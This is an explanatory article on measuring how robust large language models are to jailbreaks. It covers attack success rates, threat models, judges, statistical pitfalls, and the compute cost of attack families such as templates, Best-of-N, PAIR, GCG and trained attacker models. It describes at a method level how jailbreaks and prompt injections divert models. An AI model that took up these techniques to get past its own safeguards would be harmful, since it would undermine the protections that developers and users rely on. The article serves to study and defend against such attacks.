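# Auditing the adversarial robustness of large language models at scale

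## What a robustness audit measures and why it is costly

A robustness audit of a large language model measures how often, and at what cost, a deliberate attacker can make the model do what its developer meant to prevent. Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers want them to help with nearly all tasks but refuse a limited range, such as writing working ransomware. An auditor sends the model many inputs designed to get past its refusals, judges the responses, and reports how often the attacks succeeded. These audits have grown large. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful tasks against models from the AI company Anthropic, and dropped one of the planned campaigns because it cost too much.

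### How a model comes to refuse, and how refusal fails

A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. The developer then trains the model to follow instructions and refuse some of them. People or other models compare candidate responses, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. For a harmful request, the preferred response is a refusal. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, and it is most dependable on inputs that resemble the training examples. Newer models reason at length before they answer, which, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), helps them follow its written policies. This reasoning is also a product of training and can fail in the same way.

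Developers therefore put other safeguards around the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers (programs that sort text into allowed and disallowed) and later detection of abuse from records. Classifiers also block some harmless requests. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a margin of harmless requests close to the harmful ones, and it widened that margin for its model Fable 5, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer harmful requests.

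A language model can refuse an input once and answer the same input the next time. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model as a function that maps a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ to a probability for every possible next token, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software samples one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. If a refusal and an answer both have a fair probability of starting, the user could see either one.

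Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, the verdict (refusal, partial help or full compliance) changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Some verdicts changed even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. Larsen attributes this to small arithmetic differences on the graphics processor and to inconsistent judging. For one model, the verdict on a single response matched the verdict from many responses only 92.5% of the time. These were small models, and the big commercial ones may be more consistent. But an auditor who samples once per request gets a noisy measurement, and a real attacker who gets a refusal can send the same request again.

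A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it, or set it up, to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes jailbreaks to two problems in training. First, the training objectives can compete, so an attacker can write an input that the model can't refuse without going against what it learned about following instructions or continuing text plausibly. Second, safety training covers less ground than the original training on text, so a model may have learned to read an encoding or an obscure format without ever having seen a refusal in it. Attacks based on these two ideas worked on over 96% of the requests tested against the leading models of the time. Crude disguises have since stopped working on the best models, as the figures further down show, but rewording and persuasion still work.

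In a prompt injection, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. This is possible because the user's instructions and the web page both reach the model as text. A diverted model can do more harm when it can take more actions. The browser agent described in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) views pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser, so a diverted agent can act through the user's accounts. OpenAI's system card calls injection through material the model reads "indirect", and calls a user's own attempt to override the developer's instructions "direct" prompt injection.

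### The five parts of an audit

An audit consists of a set of requests, an attack, a target, a judge, and a rule for adding up the results. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) shows that changing any of these can alter what the final number means, and that many published comparisons between models or between attacks fail for this reason.

A request is one harmful task that the auditor tries to get the target to carry out. The set of requests stands in for everything an attacker might want, so its mix affects the audit's result. Franco's 7,826 requests fall into 55 subcategories of 28 to 599 requests each, so a plain average over all requests mostly reflects the big subcategories.

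The attack is the procedure that turns a request into inputs for the target. Each input sent and the response to it make up one attempt. Some attacks disguise every request in the same way. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted against the particular defence under test, often by rewording the input after each refusal. Automated red-teaming is the use of programs, now mostly other language models, to generate and run the attacks.

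The threat model determines which attacks are fair. It is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and how much they can spend. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. A bank worried about burglars gives the team lockpicks and rope, while a bank worried about people talking their way in gives them personnel files, and neither test reveals much about the other danger. For language models, the main difference in access is between white-box attackers, who have the model's weights and internal computations, and black-box attackers, who see only its outputs.

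The target of an audit may be the bare model or the model with its filters and tools. OpenAI, for example, measured the jailbreak resistance of GPT-6 Astra without the classifiers that surround it in actual use, which is sensible but describes only one layer of the product. The target also includes settings that look trivial. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that the number of tokens the target may generate could shift measured attack success by up to 30% under the word-matching judges common at the time.

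The judge is the person, classifier or language model that decides whether a response counts as a success for the attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the criterion it is supposed to apply, and note that a criterion can be precise but worthless, such as a rule that a response is unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Franco used five language models from five companies as judges and counted a success when at least four voted for it. The published success rate against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was 5.8%. On the same responses, it would have been 10.4% if one vote had been enough and 1.4% if all five had been required.

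That leaves the adding up. The usual summary is the attack success rate, or ASR. For a single request y and N inputs x₁, …, x_N, Mazeika and colleagues define it as

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the target's response to input i, and c is 1 if the judge counts that response as a success and 0 otherwise. This is a rate per attempt. An auditor can also report the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds, written ASR@N, and the two can lie far apart. Suppose an auditor makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests and gets 20 successes. The rate per attempt is 2%. If the successes fall on 20 different requests, ASR@10 is 20%; if they all fall on two requests, it is 2%. A test on prompt injections from the security company Gray Swan, which OpenAI reports in its system card, is of the second kind: the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts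 was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A published success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Franco reports success on 8.5% of "attempts" against Opus 4.8 for a tree search, which tries many rewordings, and on 0.17% for fixed disguises, a fiftyfold gap. But an "attempt" in the tree search is a whole search on one request, with many inputs, whereas each fixed disguise is a single input and every request got six of them. The 80 successes of the fixed disguises cover at most about 1% of the 7,826 requests, so the tree search's success rate per request is at least eight times as high.

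### How an audit differs from a benchmark, human red-teaming and a proof

A fixed benchmark sends the same stored inputs to every model. It takes few resources to run and is repeatable, but CSET notes that a static set cannot adapt to a model's answers and becomes outdated unless somebody keeps adding new attacks. It can also skew comparisons between model generations. OpenAI says its earlier models were bound to look worse on its fixed set of jailbreaks, because the attackers who supplied them had been instructed to break those models. In an audit with adaptive attacks, the auditor starts a new search for attacks on each model, but may still use a benchmark's requests and its judge.

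In open-ended human red-teaming, testers look for whatever failures they can find. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks from one such effort. Testers find kinds of failure that nobody thought to put on a list of requests, and a single success shows that a weakness exists. But the exercise doesn't readily give a success rate that carries over to another model, because the count depends on where the testers happened to spend their time.

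A proof of robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no input from some defined set can succeed as an attack. Researchers have worked on robust defences for image classifiers for longer than for language models, but Zou and colleagues report that the best methods are slow, make the classifier less accurate on ordinary images, and usually hold only against a narrowly defined kind of attack. Language adds a further difficulty because users can type anything. A guarantee limited to small changes of wording would not cover most jailbreaks.

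An audit that finds nothing therefore shows only that these attacks failed within this budget. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes such a result as evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases tested. Even for the same attack, zero successes in 300 independent attempts is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 1%, and it gives no estimate for a cleverer attack. Judging can also miss successes. Franco's panel saw only responses that a quick automatic scorer had flagged, so any successes the scorer missed went uncounted, and the published rates are lower bounds.

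### A short history

Until 2022 people wrote most test inputs by hand. That year Perez and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, had one language model write half a million questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to check the replies. Over 18,000 of the questions (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used gradients, the same mathematical signal that guides training, to find strings of tokens that overcame the safeguards of small open models when added to the end of a request. The strings also worked on commercial models whose internals the researchers could not see, succeeding up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% of the time on Anthropic's Claude. By then nearly every research group had its own way of scoring. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine incompatible set-ups. In 2024 they released HarmBench, with 510 standard requests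 and shared judges, and ran 18 attacks against 33 models and defences. No attack or defence was effective in every case. By 2026 developers were training models specifically to attack other models. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-Red works like a human tester, sending an input, checking the response and trying again. OpenAI used its output to harden GPT-5.6.

### Where the cost comes from

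Automated attackers made a single attempt easy, and auditors responded by making a great many. The total number of attempts is the number of requests times attacks, attempts per request and versions of the model, and the results then have to be judged. Applying six fixed disguises to 7,826 requests takes 46,956 attempts per model. An adaptive attack takes more, because each run contains many attempts and a second model has to write every one. Franco's iterative-refinement attack could send up to 96 inputs for one request. Judging added 34,200 verdicts, five for each of the 6,840 results flagged after the quick scorer had thrown out most of the responses. White-box work also takes processor time. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025), an ensemble of six attacks took about 144 hours on one graphics processor per model for 300 requests.

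An audit's results may not hold for the next release. Over the two attack families that Franco ran in full against all three models, the success rate rose from 2.7% on Fable 5 to 8.2% on its successor, Fable 5.1. Part of that rise may come from a newer attacking model in the later round, and nobody has rerun the attacks on the older target to find out. On requests about child safety, however, the tree search succeeded roughly half as often against the newer model. An auditor who carried over the last version's results would have underestimated the overall success rate and overestimated the tree search's success on child safety requests. For Astra, OpenAI retested every jailbreak it had found before and also ran a new round of red-teaming, so the work grows with each release.

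An audit that takes less money or time is efficient only if it leads to the same decision as the full audit, with a known error. The fixed disguises made up 70% of the runs Franco counted against Opus 4.8 and produced 6% of the confirmed successes. Leaving them out would have saved less than the 70% suggests, because each of those runs was a single input, and the auditor could only have known in hindsight that it was safe. Against a model that had never learned to refuse encoded requests, the same cut would have removed the attack that mattered. A proxy, a cheap test whose result the auditor uses to predict the result of an expensive one, has the same problem. Until somebody has run both tests on enough models to know how often they disagree, the auditor can't estimate the proxy's error.

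## Deciding what the audit is to measure

A cheaper audit can reach the same decision as a full one only if the auditor has settled what the full one should find out. Security testers usually start with this step. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, for example, lists defining objectives and scope before studying the system or designing attacks. Researchers often skip it. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or used whatever their judging software counted as harmful.

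### Writing the question down

"How easily can people jailbreak our assistant?" is too vague for an audit to answer. It leaves open which people, what they want and what counts as getting it. Chouldechova and colleagues pin such questions down with a threat model in three parts:

M = (s, D, C)

Here s is the success criterion, the rule by which an ideal expert would score any response to a given request as 1 or 0. D is a distribution of requests, describing what attackers ask for and how often, and the auditor's list should be a sample from it. C covers the conditions on the attacker, such as access, information and resources. Together with a rule for combining repeated attempts, these three choices define α, the probability that the attack succeeds on a request drawn from D. The measured ASR estimates α using an imperfect judge and a limited list of requests.

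For example, a company that plans to release a chat assistant might worry that outsiders will use it for fraud and for breaking into computers. It could compile 200 requests for help with these crimes and measure the share for which a person without access to the weights can get usable help from the assistant with its filters on, using one particular automated attack and 100 attempts per request. A fraud or security specialist would decide what counts as "usable".

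The attack randomly rewords the request and opens a new conversation for every attempt, so no attempt depends on an earlier one. The auditor makes all 100 attempts on each of the 200 requests, even when an early one succeeds, for a total of 20,000. The judge flags 400 attempts as successes, spread across 60 requests.

### Two correct rates from one audit

The company can now report two success rates. Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the judge flags attempt j at request i, and 0 otherwise. For R requests with N attempts each,

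ASR per attempt = (1/RN) · Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ = 400/20,000 = 2%

ASR@N = (1/R) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cᵢⱼ = 60/200 = 30%

The maximum in the second line is 1 if any attempt at request i succeeded.

Both figures are correct. The 2% is the chance that a single attempt at a randomly chosen request succeeds. A team that handles abuse could use it to estimate how many harmful answers will get out per thousand attacking messages (about 20, if real attackers use this attack and ask for the same mix of things). The 30% is the share of requests that yield at least one usable answer in 100 attempts. A company worried about a determined fraudster needs this figure, because the fraudster only has to succeed once. It would probably be higher with more attempts.

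The same 400 successes could have produced an ASR@100 anywhere from 2% to 100%, depending on how they were distributed across the requests. If every attempt on every request had a 2% chance of success, the expected ASR@100 would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The observed 30% is far lower because the successes were concentrated in 60 of the requests, where the attack succeeded about once in 15 attempts. On the other 140, all 100 attempts on each request failed. Neither the per-attempt rate nor ASR@100 shows how quickly the first success came. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) criticizes the standard ASR for counting a success the same whether it took one query or the whole budget.

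Readers can't always calculate both the per-prompt and per-response rates from published figures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and found four (1.2%) for which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But it sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not publish how many of them were harmful. The missing per-response rate is closer to users' experience, because users receive individual responses.

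The choice of unit also affects how sure the auditor can be. Treating the 20,000 attempts in the invented audit as independent samples gives the 2% a 95% margin of about ±0.2 percentage points. This is too narrow, because attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per request and ρ is the correlation between them. Even if the 400 successes were spread evenly over the 60 requests, ρ would be about 0.04 and the 20,000 attempts would be equivalent to about 4,200 independent ones. The margin would double to ±0.4 points, and an uneven spread would widen it further. Adaptive attacks reduce the effective sample size much more, because Kaur counts 100 inputs from an expert who adjusts each one after seeing the last response as a single trial.

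### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues are mainly concerned with comparisons between two success rates. Suppose a new jailbreak succeeds on 65% of requests and an older one on 40%. They liken this to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment, and 40% on the standard one, are alive after three years. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, but a doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is making a claim about future patients and assuming that three-year survival matters more than, for example, side effects or cost. And if the researchers had measured survival after two years in one group and three in the other, the comparison would be invalid no matter how many patients took part.

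They derive two conditions from this. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities, the two αs. Measurement validity means that each measured rate is a good estimate of its α. Confidence intervals alone can't establish either condition, because they account only for chance variation in the sample.

Jailbreak researchers have published a comparison between attacks that were given very different numbers of attempts. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings used to sample the model's response. They reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests against the open model Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for the gradient search of Zou and colleagues. But Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model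 picked the most promising one for the judge. The gradient search got a single response, using the string it had reached after 500 steps. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so these results don't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the gradient search 392 attempts as well, using strings it built along the way.

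They also reran the experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. They used the same 100 requests and took 49 responses to each one under every setting, adding two higher temperatures. On the 13B model the success rate per attempt stayed near 20% across the settings, except at the highest temperatures. ASR@49 climbed as the temperature rose. (On the smaller 7B model the rate per attempt also rose, more clearly.)

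This happened because a higher temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above it. If one request succeeds 40% of the time and another never does, the average success rate per attempt is 20% and ASR@49 is 50%. If the chances change to 38% and 2%, the average rate is still 20%, but ASR@49 rises to about 81%, because 49 attempts at 2% produce at least one success 63% of the time. An auditor who reports ASR@N therefore has to fix the sampling settings beforehand and publish them.

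Simply repeating a request is a strong attack. Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries per request, but sent the unaltered request only once as a baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a very high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model and most of the others below 60%, though under a different judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect at an ordinary temperature. Llama 2 7B produced no successes when sampled once on each of 50 unaltered requests. When it was sampled 100 times on each, it produced at least one success on half of the requests according to the paper's strictest automatic judge, and on roughly 42% according to the researchers' own informal reading. An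 audit of an elaborate attack should include this baseline, with the same number of attempts, to show how much the elaboration adds.

A comparison of two success rates can make sense conceptually and still mislead because one rate is badly measured. Chu and colleagues reported success above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, arguably in seven and not in two. Many of the ten asked only whether the model was able or willing to do something. Errors by the judge can also distort a comparison. A judge that is 80% accurate on each of two equally vulnerable systems can still score them at 46% and 60% if its mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them.

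### What to decide before the first attempt

The company in the invented audit chose to test its assistant with the filters on. That choice can change a result about sixtyfold. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that prompt injections diverted Opus 4.8 on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A release decision needs the figure with safeguards, because it describes the system customers will use. The figure without them shows how well the model resists an attacker who gets past the filters, and whether its training has improved. The standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation are also part of the system being tested. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where those instructions cover safety, than through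 its API with no instructions.

What the target can do matters as much. VentureBeat reports that one prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts against the earlier Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface.

The auditor must next decide what kind of attacker to assume. A company that publishes its model's weights has to assume white-box attacks, because anyone can download the weights. One that sells access through a website can concentrate on black-box attacks, although attack strings found on open models have sometimes worked on closed ones. CSET gives the example of an office assistant that can read and send email. An outsider might hide instructions in a message to make it leak company data. The same assistant might also destroy company systems while working for an employee who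 meant no harm. An audit that uses hidden instructions covers the leak but provides little evidence about the destruction, since the people involved, the harm and the consequences all differ. The auditor should also record who carries out the attacks and with what instructions, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the make-up of the red team among the factors that can significantly change the results.

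The number of attempts should depend on how long this attacker would keep trying and how soon an account ban would stop them. The success rate VentureBeat gives rises from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards on. Changing the number of attempts allowed can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two on the open model Vicuna. Repeated rewording, in five separate searches of up to five rounds, succeeded on 64% of requests, and a single attempt with a fictional scenario succeeded on 32%. They then limited each attack to at most five responses per request by cutting the rewording to one search and giving the scenario five attempts. The rewording fell to 16% and the scenario rose to 66%. Part of that change may come from the search having fewer starting points, which the experiment can't separate from the effect of the number of responses.

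The success criterion has to specify which harms count and how much. Wan and colleagues judge a response by whether it does what the request asked or by whether it could cause harm, depending on the severity of the request. If the request is about weapons or hacking, a response that gives steps counts as a success for the attacker even if the steps wouldn't work. A fake news story counts only if it could plausibly do damage, so an obviously absurd story about a public figure doesn't count, even though the model complied.

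An auditor can also give grave harms more weight in the average, but separate rates with separate limits are safer, because a weighted average would still let improvement on petty refund scams offset failures on ransomware. The company's 30% could come entirely from such scams, or it could include every request for ransomware on the list. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody has matched the difficulty of requests across categories. The requests in one category may be much harder than those in another, so the separate rates don't show which category is more dangerous. Comparing the rates makes sense if the requests in each category are a sample of what real users send.

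A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Wrongly refusing legitimate requests is a product failure, and an auditor who ignores it will reward a developer for making the assistant useless. The auditor should measure these refusals separately from the ASR because they require different inputs. XSTest, a test set that Kaur discusses, has 250 safe prompts for this purpose. Only three of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed measured whether the model remained useful. The company should set a limit for wrong refusals as well as for successful attacks.

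Kaur wants developers to register the harm categories, the smallest rate they need to detect, the sampling plan and the decision rule before they decide on a release. Otherwise a developer could see results of 2% and 30% and report only the 2%.

### What loosely comparable rates are still good for

Few published success rates would meet both of Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions. Kaur accepts the criticisms of safety benchmarks but disagrees with critics who conclude that the benchmarks are close to worthless. Chouldechova and colleagues apply their own argument only to rates that people want to compare, not to red-teaming meant just to find failures.

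The company can use its 60 vulnerable requests without comparing them to anything. It can read the responses to the successful attacks, look for what they have in common and fix the shared weakness. Suppose a competitor ran a similar audit with 50 attempts and a stricter judge. The companies couldn't use the two rates to rank their assistants, but if both audits found weaknesses on requests about forged invoices, both companies would have a good reason to investigate those requests first.

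Large differences can also be detected with fairly imprecise measurement. Wan and colleagues had eight automatic judges score the same responses from two models. According to all eight, a white-box attack that disables refusal inside the model had a higher success rate than the gradient search, by 58 to 91 percentage points. Under the gradient search, the two models' rates were close, at 4.2% and 5.0% by human labels, and two of the judges disagreed about which model was weaker. The judges' rates were accurate enough to identify the more serious attack but not to rank the models.

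Ranking also takes more data than setting an upper limit. By Kaur's calculation, an auditor needs about 3,700 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model with a 0.5% harm rate is safer than one with a 1% rate. About 300 independent requests without a success are enough to set an upper limit of 1% on a single model's rate. An audit of 500 requests could therefore support a claim about one model but would be far too small to show which of two is safer.

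Loose rates are more trustworthy when they are high. Once somebody has checked the responses, a high rate shows a weakness the developer can work on, whatever the rate elsewhere. A low rate may only mean that the attack was weak. The company tried just one attack on the 140 requests that never succeeded, so it has no grounds yet for treating them as safe.

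## Choosing attacks and comparing their cost

The company in the hypothetical audit has already tried random rewordings, so trying another hundred on each of the 140 remaining requests would mostly repeat that work. A different kind of attack might succeed immediately, because attacks differ in what they vary and in what guides the search. They also differ in how much computing each step takes, by a factor of about seven between the most and least demanding attacks in the calculation below.

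### Five ways to search for a jailbreak

In the simplest search, the auditor puts each request into every template on a short list of ready-made disguises. This needs only black-box access, and each step requires one response from the target and one verdict from the judge. Templates find gaps in the coverage of safety training.

Where such a gap exists, few attacks do better than templates. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks by the number of attempts they made. One set of eight templates succeeded on an average of 91% of requests across five models. Only one of the eight attacks allowed up to 100 attempts did better. Against newer commercial models, with different requests and a stricter judge, the same templates succeeded on 33% of requests for GPT-5 and 11% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

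Best-of-N makes small random changes to the request, such as scrambling letters, and keeps sampling until a response passes the judge or the attempts run out. The company's attack belongs to this family. It needs the same access as templates and costs the same per step, but it never runs out of variations to try. It doesn't use the results of earlier attempts to choose later ones.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made up to 10,000 variations of each of 159 requests. They succeeded on 78% of the requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.6% when they sent each plain request once. On three leading models, 500 variations had 3.5 to 22 times the success rate of 500 repetitions of the plain request. When they sent a successful input again, it worked only about 20% of the time. Best-of-N therefore finds failures that are unlikely on any single attempt,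 and a developer can't fix them by blocking specific inputs. The method is weak when attempts are limited. With 20 attempts per request, He and colleagues had success rates of 7% on GPT-5 and 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses a second language model, the attacker model, to write an input and repeatedly revise it based on the target's replies. It finds contexts or arguments that make the target treat a harmful request as acceptable. PAIR needs black-box access, and each step requires running the attacker model as well as the target.

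PAIR's refinement step may contribute little. *LIAR* (2024) re-examined PAIR with GPT-3.5 as the target and traced most of PAIR's success to the attacker model's first inputs, written before it had seen any reply. If that holds for other targets, PAIR is mostly repeated sampling with a better source of variation.

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the gradient search of Zou and colleagues, improves a string at the end of the request one token at a time. At each step it uses the model's gradients to estimate which substitutions would most raise the probability of a reply that starts by agreeing. It samples a batch of the promising substitutions, runs each resulting string through the model and keeps the best. This takes white-box access and a lot of computing. The strings often look like gibberish, so GCG can find weaknesses that a person typing ordinary sentences would be unlikely to find.

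A filter for unnatural text stops ordinary GCG almost completely, but GCG still works when its search is restricted to strings that pass such a filter. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) found that this restriction reduced GCG's average success rate over ten open models only from 28% to 24%.

Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model instead of searching for each input separately. The attacker writes inputs, a judge scores the target's responses, and training makes high-scoring inputs more likely. The trained attacker needs only black-box access to the target and can write an input for a new request immediately, so most of the computation happens before the audit starts.

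The compute used to train an attacker varies enormously. *Active Attacks* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker mostly on a single graphics processor. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used 16 processors, half of them to host the judge, for about 15 hours per pass through the training data. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with roughly as much compute as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models, according to *GPT-Red* (2026).

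Some designs avoid querying the target during training. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trained ten small add-ons to an attacker model, one for each style of attack, such as role play or slang. Training rewarded any input that a safety classifier rated as unsafe. During the audit, a selection rule shifts attempts towards the styles that have worked on the target. On the open model Llama 2 7B, the better of two selection rules succeeded on 69% of requests within ten attempts, compared with 7.5% for PAIR. The record of which styles worked also shows the developer which kinds of persuasion the model handles badly.

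Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, query the target but reduce the number of queries needed. They train on pairs of inputs, one that scored high and one that scored low, and can reuse each scored response several times, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs fresh responses at every step.

### What one step costs

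The number of attempts is a poor measure for comparing these attacks, since a single GCG step runs the target more than a hundred times before it sends anything to the judge. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compare attacks by the amount of computation they use. They borrow the idea from cryptography, where a system's strength is measured by its work factor, the amount of calculation needed to break it. Their unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication, and a TFLOP is a trillion of these. Unlike running time, the number of operations doesn't depend on the hardware.

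For each token it handles, a language model uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters that handles L tokens therefore needs

C ≈ 2 · N · L

operations. From this rule Ehghaghi and colleagues build a price for one step of each attack:

template step = 2 · N(target) · L(reply) + 2 · N(judge) · L(judge's input)

PAIR step = template step + 2 · N(attacker) · L(attacker's text)

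GCG step = template step + (128 + 3) · 2 · N(target) · L(request and string)

The 128 in the last line is the number of candidate strings that the software tries at each step. The 3 covers the gradient. A backward pass through the model takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, and the researchers add the equivalent of one more forward pass for sorting through the possible substitutions.

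A target with 8 billion parameters takes 2 × 8 billion × 250 FLOPs, or 4 TFLOPs, to generate a reply of 250 tokens. A judge of the same size takes 32 TFLOPs to process 2,000 tokens, so a template step takes 36 TFLOPs in total. PAIR adds about 7 TFLOPs if its attacker model has 7 billion parameters and processes 500 tokens. For GCG, if the request and adversarial string total 100 tokens, computing the gradient and evaluating the candidates takes about 210 TFLOPs, which brings the whole step to about 246.

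The judge accounts for nearly 90% of the compute in a template step. An auditor needs the judge, but a fraudster can read the replies himself. Without the judge, a template step takes 4 TFLOPs and a GCG step takes 214, so the gap between them grows from sevenfold to more than fiftyfold. The formulas therefore describe an auditor's compute better than an attacker's. If the assistant in the invented audit were a model of this size, the 20,000 attempts would have taken 720,000 TFLOPs, 640,000 of them for judging, so even an attack that needed no compute would have reduced the total by only about 11%.

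### From steps to a curve

To compare whole attacks, Ehghaghi and colleagues plot a risk-compute curve. For each limit on the number of steps, they calculate the share of requests for which the attack succeeds within that limit (the risk) and the average compute used per request. The attack on each request ends once it succeeds, so later steps add less compute per request on average.

Suppose each template step uses 36 TFLOPs, and that 30 requests out of 100 succeed at the first step and 20 more at the second. The curve starts at 30% risk for 36 TFLOPs. The second step runs only on the remaining 70 requests, so it adds 0.7 × 36 TFLOPs to the average compute per request, and the next point is 50% risk for about 61 TFLOPs. The compute to 50% risk, written C@0.5, is therefore about 61 TFLOPs. It is infinite if the attack never reaches 50% risk within its limit.

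C@0.5 can't distinguish between two attacks that both stay below 50%. For those cases Ehghaghi and colleagues add average efficiency, which they define as the area under the curve divided by the largest amount of compute spent:

AE = (1/C_max) · ∫ R dC

By this definition, AE is the average height of the curve, a number between 0 and 1. The published values are a few thousandths of risk per TFLOP, so the researchers seem to have divided by compute a second time. The resulting figure measures risk gained per unit of compute, which is how they use it. By that measure, PAIR is seven times as efficient as GCG on one model where neither attack reached 50%.

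### What the comparison found

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG, PAIR and a set of eight templates against ten open models, for at most ten steps per request. The table below shows some of their results on the 200 HarmBench requests. Each cell gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in TFLOPs as published, followed by the share of requests that succeeded within ten steps.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
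|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B parameters | 20.0; 99% | 15.5; 99% | 8.2; 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 399.7; 73% | 38.9; 97% | 22.8; 94% |
| Qwen3, 4B | never; 36% | 31.3; 98% | 21.2; 86% |
| Qwen3, 4B, with safety training | 189.0; 67% | 44.8; 75% | 24.5; 83% |
| Tulu 3, 8B, after the first training stage | never; 31% | never; 42% | 52.4; 50% |
| Tulu 3, 8B, after the last stage | 503.6; 54% | 72.4; 79% | 25.7; 90% |

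From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. On a second set of 100 requests, which partly overlapped with the first, the increases were 19.8-fold and 2.7-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against attacks that need a lot of compute but poorly against those that need little.

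Part of that contrast arises because a bigger model takes more compute to run. With the text lengths from the worked case, a GCG step takes 45 TFLOPs on the 0.5B model and 219 on the 7B model, nearly five times as many. To account for the full 20-fold rise, GCG must also have needed about four times as many steps on the larger model. The compute for a template step hardly changes with the target's size, because the judge accounts for most of it, so almost all of the 2.8-fold rise comes from needing roughly 2.5 times as many steps. An attacker does need more compute per step, but that is because the model is larger, not because it is better at refusing.

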